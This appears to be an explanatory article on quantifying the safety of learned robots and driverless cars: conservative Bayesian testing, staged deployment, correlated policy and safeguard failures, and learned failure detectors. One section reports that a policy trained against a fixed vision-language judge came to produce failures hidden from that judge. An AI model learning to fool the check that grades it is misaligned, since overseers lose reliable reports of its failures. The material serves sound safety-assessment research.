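A robot's log may record that a trial failed but not whether the robot dropped a cup or hit someone. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied the effect of this missing detail. Their example is a monitor that either allows a driverless car's planned movement or intervenes. The monitor can err by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, and the claim concerns the combined rate of both errors.

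When the monitor made no errors, leaving error types out of the log made no difference. But after about 900 billion correct decisions and one error, an assessor who knew the error's type needed about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, roughly 1,000 times as many as an assessor whose log didn't record the type. Both assessors used conservative Bayesian inference.

The difference arises because a good monitor's few errors could all be needless interventions, in which case it would almost never miss a danger. One missed danger is then strong evidence that the monitor is bad. An assessor who knows only that an error occurred can't conclude this, because the error may have been a needless intervention, which a good monitor could easily make.

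In these calculations, the assessor had stated a lowest plausible rate for each type of error. If the assessor could state one only for the combined rate, a single error of known type permanently reduced confidence to zero. If the log did not record the type of that same error, confidence still appeared able to recover.

Conservative Bayesian inference finds the lowest confidence consistent with the data and model that the assessor supplies. If those leave out something important, the result can still be too optimistic. When a log doesn't record the type of each failure, Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation for every possible combination of types and taking the lowest result. For two failures that could each be a drop or a collision, the combinations are two drops, two collisions or one of each. A robot developer can avoid most of this work by recording what happened in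 each failed trial.

### Evidence from an earlier version

Developers of learned robots often retrain the policy between tests. Trials of the old version do not automatically count as evidence about the new one, because retraining can make a policy worse, as it seemed to in He and colleagues' banana test.

Discarding all the old trials would ignore how much the two policies probably have in common. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives a conservative method for using an old system's record when its replacement is thought to be better. Zhao and colleagues apply the idea to driverless cars. The assessor states a probability *φ* that the new version's failure rate is no higher than the old one's, and the method again uses the least favourable prior consistent with this.

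Suppose the old policy has completed 830 trials without a failure, which gives 95% confidence that it fails at most once in 1,000. The number of failure-free trials that the new policy needs for the same claim depends heavily on *φ*:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Failure-free trials needed for the new version |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 240 |
| 80% | 2,190 |

If the assessor is 80% confident that the new policy is no worse than the old one, the new policy needs more trials than the old one did. The old policy's 830 trials were enough only because the assessor was already 90% confident that it met the target of 1 in 10,000. The assessor's belief about the new policy is weaker. The same thing happened in Zhao and colleagues' example, where an old version had driven 69 million miles without a death. The new version needed to drive about another 170 million miles at 80%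 confidence, compared with 19 million at 99%.

More failure-free trials of the old policy can eventually increase the amount of testing the new one needs. At *φ* = 99%, 5,000 such trials would be enough to release the new policy without testing it. But after 100,000, the new policy would need about 9,300 trials of its own, assuming that every policy has a failure rate of at least one in a million trials. Such a long record suggests that the old policy was far better than its target, which makes it more likely that the assessor is dealing with the 1% case, in which an excellent policy has been followed by a worse one.

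High values of *φ* are hard to justify for rare failures, because an ordinary comparison of two policies mainly measures common failures. The developer could look at previous updates instead, but even if none of 20 earlier updates had raised the tail failure rate, the 95% upper bound on the share of updates that raise it would be 14%. Few developers know the tail failure rate of any version, so most could not establish even that record. A value of 80% therefore seems more realistic than 99%, and at 80% the old trials do little to reduce the number of new trials needed.

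The same reasoning applies when an unchanged policy is used in new surroundings. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a driverless car that moves from winter to summer driving in one city. Difficult situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. They estimate that 1,000 failure-free winter runs can replace about 120 summer runs, and that further winter runs add less and less evidence. They leave software updates to future work.

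### Releasing robots in stages

A developer who cannot test enough before release may have to learn from robots already in use. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes why this is circular for driverless cars, since uncertainty makes large-scale use hard to justify and only large-scale use can resolve that uncertainty.

Staged deployment avoids this circularity because each stage requires evidence only for the next limited period of operation. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains how this can work for aircraft. Flight tests can't show that a new type will operate without a catastrophic failure for its whole lifetime, but they need only give enough confidence in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. Operation during those six months then provides evidence for the next period, when the fleet is larger.

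In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) turn this practice into a conservative Bayesian method. They calculate a *confidence horizon*, the amount of further operation during which the chance of an accident stays below an accepted limit. Accident-free operation extends the horizon, and the company can plan its fleet's growth around it.

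Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a robot will practically never injure anyone, and has no evidence about how often it would do so otherwise. Let *q* be the chance that a dangerous robot gets through one episode without an injury. After *n* episodes without one, the chance of at least one injury in the next *m* is

0.1(*q*ⁿ − *q*ⁿ⁺ᵐ) / (0.9 + 0.1*q*ⁿ)

The assessor does not know *q*, so uses the value that makes this chance highest. After 30,000 episodes without an injury, the chance of an injury is at most 0.4% in the next 3,000 episodes, 2.6% in the next 30,000 and 7.3% in the next 300,000. Littlewood and Strigini's formula, which assumes no such prior confidence, would give about one half for the next 30,000.

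If the company accepts a 2.6% risk, a fleet that makes 5,000 attempts a day can operate for six days before the next review. If no one is injured in those six days, the company has a total of 60,000 attempts without an injury, and the fleet can make another 60,000 at the same risk. These also take six days if the company has doubled the fleet by then. Doubling it again halfway through would bring the next review forward. Bishop and colleagues likewise find that the horizon, measured in calendar time, grows more slowly for an expanding fleet than for one of constant size.

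The customers in the first stage still face an unmeasured risk, and the calculation depends as much on the 90% prior confidence as on the clean record. Staging helps because the company can stop after the first injury, while few robots are in use. The company would also need to report injuries quickly, since a larger fleet can cause several more before anyone reacts.

These methods come mainly from work on nuclear protection systems and road vehicles, and the robot figures above are hypothetical. Bishop and colleagues' closest example to a manipulation robot is a self-moving crane in a factory. They expect it to be easier to build confidence in such machines, which do limited tasks in protected surroundings and change slowly. A learned kitchen robot works in less predictable surroundings, and its developer may want to retrain it every week. To use 30,000 clean episodes as evidence in the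 next stage, the developer would have to leave the policy unchanged or justify a high value of *φ* for each update.

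## Combining a policy with a separate safeguard

A *safeguard* is a separate mechanism meant to stop the robot before it can hurt anyone. It may be a laser scanner that stops the motors when somebody comes too close, or a second neural network that detects signs of a coming failure. If the safeguard worked reliably, a developer could retrain the policy every week without changing the safeguard.

### Multiplying two failure rates

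Suppose a policy makes a dangerous error in 1 of every 1,000 trials, and a safeguard misses 1 of every 1,000 dangers that testers stage. Multiplying the two rates gives one harmful event in a million trials. Ruling out a higher rate directly would take about 3 million trials without harm. Testing the parts separately takes only about 3,700 failure-free trials of each to show with 95% confidence that neither fails more than once in 1,000.

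The multiplication assumes that the safeguard is no more likely to miss a danger caused by the policy's own errors than one that testers staged. Suppose instead that 5% of the policy's errors happen because something has blocked a camera that the safeguard also uses. The safeguard misses all of these and 1 in 1,000 of the rest, so the rate of harm is

0.001 × (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.001) = 51 in a million

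Nearly all of this comes from the blocked camera. A safeguard that missed only 1 in 10,000 of the other errors would lower the total from 51 to 50. Reducing the shared causes helps far more:

| Share of policy errors whose cause also blinds the safeguard | Harmful events per million trials |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 0.1% | 2 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 5% | 51 |
| 20% | 201 |

Giving the safeguard its own camera removes this cause, and a tester can check this by covering the policy's camera and staging some dangers. But both devices may still share a power supply, and steam from one pan can cloud both lenses.

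A policy and a safeguard can also fail together without sharing any parts, because some scenes are hard for both. Suppose 1% of scenes contain glass objects. The policy errs in 10% of these scenes, the safeguard misses 10% of the dangers in them, and neither fails elsewhere. Each has an overall failure rate of 1 in 1,000, so multiplying the two rates gives one harmful event in a million scenes. The true rate is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 100 in a million.

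### Separately written programs that failed together

Engineers met this problem earlier with redundant computers. *Redundancy* means having several components do the same job, so that one can fail harmlessly. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains that redundancy works well against physical wear because worn parts tend to fail independently. But copies of one program all contain the same mistakes, so some engineers proposed having separate teams write different versions and having the computer follow the majority of their outputs.

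Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work and gave each program its own 200 acceptance tests, since a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already run on several million inputs.

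Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and the other four succeeded on more than 99%. But on some inputs, eight programs failed at once. If all 27 had failed independently on 1% of inputs, a higher rate than any of them had, the chance of eight failing on the same input in a million tests would have been only about 1 in 5,000. Ganssle, who writes about embedded computers, quotes the study's conclusion that the results reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

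Knight and Leveson had suspected that people make the same mistakes on difficult problems even when they work alone, such as mishandling boundary cases. When they asked the programmers which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. The experiment covered one problem and mostly inexperienced programmers, so its numbers can't be carried over to robots. But a policy and a learned safeguard may have even more in common than two students' programs if both start from the same image model and train on the same recordings.

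### Can a test establish independence?

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers flight software with a target similar to the one Littlewood and Strigini discussed, at most one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. It also concludes that neither long tests nor repeated repairs could show that a program meets the target. If one experimental program kept improving at the pace of its first six repairs, finding the last fault that had to be removed would take about 340,000 years.

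If redundant versions failed independently, engineers could avoid these delays by testing each one to a modest level and multiplying the failure rates. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify that assumption at such low failure rates, and that subjective arguments are too weak to replace experiments. The same difficulty arises with the robot. To show that the safeguard misses at most 1 in 1,000 of the policy's errors, a tester needs to see it catch about 3,000 of them without a miss. The policy makes one error in 1,000 trials, so this takes about 3 million trials, as many as testing the whole robot directly. Staging the errors is much faster, but the tester then has to assume that staged errors resemble real ones.

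White (2021), who works at NASA, proposes in *Establishing Fault Tolerance for a Class of Systems by Experiment* to test the fault tolerance of some redundant computers experimentally. These computers run for a fixed period without maintenance, then are checked and have any components found to be faulty replaced. White's target is at most one failure in a billion periods, with only a one in a billion chance that a system that fails more often would pass the test. Meeting it takes 21 billion failure-free trials. If each period were a ten-hour flight, 7,000 aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 3,000 years.

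His method leaves out most of those trials. It assumes that engineers have already shown by other means that the system works correctly when all its components do, so periods in which no component fails need no testing. For the other periods, his theorems use the components' failure rates to determine what kinds of faults to inject in the laboratory, how many, when and where.

Suppose a system has four computers that fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours. Of 21 billion ten-hour periods, about 8 million would include a computer failure, and only about 1,200 would include more than one.

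This method could suit a safeguard's electronics, but a learned policy violates its main assumption because the policy can drop a greasy cup even when every camera, motor and processor works. A tester therefore cannot skip trials in which no hardware fault occurs.

### Scanners and other protective devices

A safety laser scanner sweeps a beam across a flat area around the robot and triggers a stop when something enters that area. The scanner works without predicting what the policy will do, so its designers can specify its function exactly and calculate how often the hardware will fail to perform it.

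ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, defines five *performance levels*. Each level limits how often dangerous failures may occur, which are failures that leave the machine without its protection. The last column shows how long a single device would have to run without a dangerous failure for the zero-failure bound on its failure rate to fall to the top of the level's range.

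| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free running time for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 3.4 years |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 34 years |
| c | 1 in a million to 3 in a million | 114 years |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 342 years |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 3,420 years |

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard, required performance level d by default, with a design in which no single fault disables the protection. The 2025 edition sets requirements for individual safety functions. Safety laser scanners are commonly rated level d.

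Manufacturers calculate the device's failure rate instead of waiting 342 years. They use the failure rates of the components, the arrangement of duplicate channels, and the share of dangerous faults that the device's self-checks detect. For relays and similar parts, the component rates come from switching samples until 10% have failed dangerously. Manufacturers also have to follow rules for developing the software, and they test how the device responds to deliberate faults.

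These standards don't assume that duplicate channels fail independently. Under ISO 13849-1, a design earns points for measures such as separating the cables or using different technologies, and needs at least 65 out of 100. Under IEC 61508, a more general standard, designers estimate the share of failures that would disable both channels. For sensors this is typically between 1% and 10%, which includes the 5% in the camera example. These estimates depend heavily on engineering judgement, but the claims they support are much weaker than those made in aviation. Only level e reaches what Butler and Finelli call ultrareliability, which means fewer than one failure in 10 million hours.

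As with a knocked camera, the effect of a fault also depends on how long it goes unnoticed. A device that fails dangerously once in a million hours on average will be out of order about 1 in 230 times when it is needed if someone checks it once a year, and about 1 in 83,000 times if someone checks it daily.

The rating applies only to the job in the specification. A scanner near the floor may detect a person's legs but not a hand reaching over a counter. Even with a perfect scanner, a wet floor could be a shared cause of failure, because it can make the robot slide towards someone and also lengthen its braking distance. A scanner also cannot prevent failures unrelated to distance, such as pouring boiling water into a cracked jug.

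### Learned failure detectors

A learned detector could cover some of these other failures. Testers would have to measure its miss rate on real failures because, unlike a scanner, it has no exact specification from which to calculate one. Even if it caught all 11 failures in a test, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate would be 24%.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a method that does not need examples of failure for training. It measures how unfamiliar the camera images are to the policy, and how much the planned movements vary when the policy plans several times from the same images. It raises an alarm only when both measurements stay high over a short period. The researchers set the alarm thresholds using 50 successful runs for each of three simulated tasks and ten for each of two physical tasks.

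On average across the five tasks, FIPER caught 91% of failures but also raised an alarm in 35% of successful runs. Suppose a fleet makes 5,000 attempts a day and five would end in failure. At these rates, FIPER would miss about one failure every two days and stop about 1,750 attempts a day that would have succeeded. A stricter threshold reduced false alarms to 16% of successful runs, but FIPER then caught only 72% of failures.

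FIPER's mathematical guarantee limits only false alarms, and only in successful runs like those used to set the thresholds. Römer and colleagues explain that a guarantee about missed failures would require data on failures. The guarantee also doesn't apply to the type of threshold FIPER used when it caught 91% of failures.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) describes MIND, which instead detects failures from the policy network's internal activity. MIND breaks this activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Many correspond to something recognisable, such as the gripper being about to close. A monitor learns from successful and failed attempts how these features behave before a failure. In simulation with the π0.5 policy, it caught 99% of 77 failures that it had not trained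 on, with false alarms in 3% of successful episodes. The typical alarm came ten control steps after the failure had begun, which could be too late to prevent a collision.

The results on the physical robot were much weaker. The robot had to either put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, or stack cups.

| Physical task | Failures caught | False alarms | AUROC (95% interval) | Upper 95% bound on miss rate |
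|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pot and lid | 8 of 11 | 1 of 8 | 0.84 (0.64 to 1.00) | 56% |
| Cups | 8 of 14 | 1 of 8 | 0.70 (0.49 to 0.90) | 67% |

AUROC is the chance that the monitor scores a failed attempt higher than a successful one, and guessing would give 0.5. The interval for the cups includes 0.5. These figures come from the best of several monitors on each task, so they probably overstate the method's performance. For the main version, the intervals on both tasks include 0.5.

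Ahmed and colleagues attribute the weak physical results to short recordings, not to the small number of attempts. The operator stopped the robot about two seconds after something went wrong, so only 9% to 14% of each failed recording showed the failure. Letting the robot continue would give the monitor more to learn from but might break the robot or injure someone, so most tests with dangerous failures would need the same precaution.

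Both detectors use the policy's own processing of the camera images, so they are especially vulnerable to faults that also affect the policy. FIPER would probably treat a black image as unfamiliar, but it may treat a frozen one, which did more harm in the camera-fault experiments, as normal.

A detector's miss rate can also change when the developer improves the policy. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model as the detector, judging from a final camera image whether a simulated arm had placed a cube in a tray. In one kind of failure, a "hover", the gripper still held the cube above the tray's floor. They kept the detector fixed while training the arm's policy on attempts that the simulator had confirmed as successful.

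| | Before learning | During learning |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 66.8% | 97.0% |
| Attempts ending in a hover | 15.9% | 1.8% |
| Hovers that the judge accepted as successes | 31.1% | 50.0% |
| Attempts ending in an accepted hover | 5.0% | 0.9% |

Learning removed most of the high hovers, which were easy to see. Many of the remaining hovers were below the tray's rim, which hid the gap under the cube. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of 160 above it.

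Multiplying the new hover rate by the old miss rate would have predicted accepted hovers in about 0.5% of attempts, but the actual figure was 0.9%. The robot still made far fewer undetected errors than before. Guan and colleagues found this effect with one judge, one task and one camera position, using a scripted controller whose adjustable settings may have contributed to it. Even so, the result suggests that developers should remeasure a detector's miss rate after retraining the policy, though this measurement becomes harder as failures become rarer.

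### When stopping is dangerous

A safeguard also needs a safe action to take. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals, which turned red if the programs disagreed. A train can usually wait at a red signal without danger. On the Airbus A310, the wing flap system disconnected after a disagreement, because the crew had backup procedures for landing without it.

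The safe action for a robot depends on what it is doing. If an arm stops while pouring hot water, the water may keep flowing. If the safeguard cuts the power, a gripper that needs power to stay closed will drop a heavy pan, while one that springs shut may keep someone's finger trapped. Stopping a walking robot may make it collapse onto the person the stop was meant to protect.

A safeguard's false alarms can also cause harm. Suppose a safeguard stops a humanoid unnecessarily in 1% of trials, and 1 in 100 of these stops makes it fall. That adds 100 falls per million trials. The safeguard may still be worthwhile if the policy makes 1,000 dangerous errors per million trials, but if the policy makes only 10, the safeguard adds 100 falls and prevents at most 10 errors.

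IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, allows stops that keep the motors powered while the machine comes to rest, and in some cases afterwards. An arm could use that time to put down a pan, and a humanoid could crouch. But the safeguard then also depends on the program that controls the crouch. If that program is a learned policy too, it needs separate evidence that it works in conditions that could trigger the stop, such as a wet floor.
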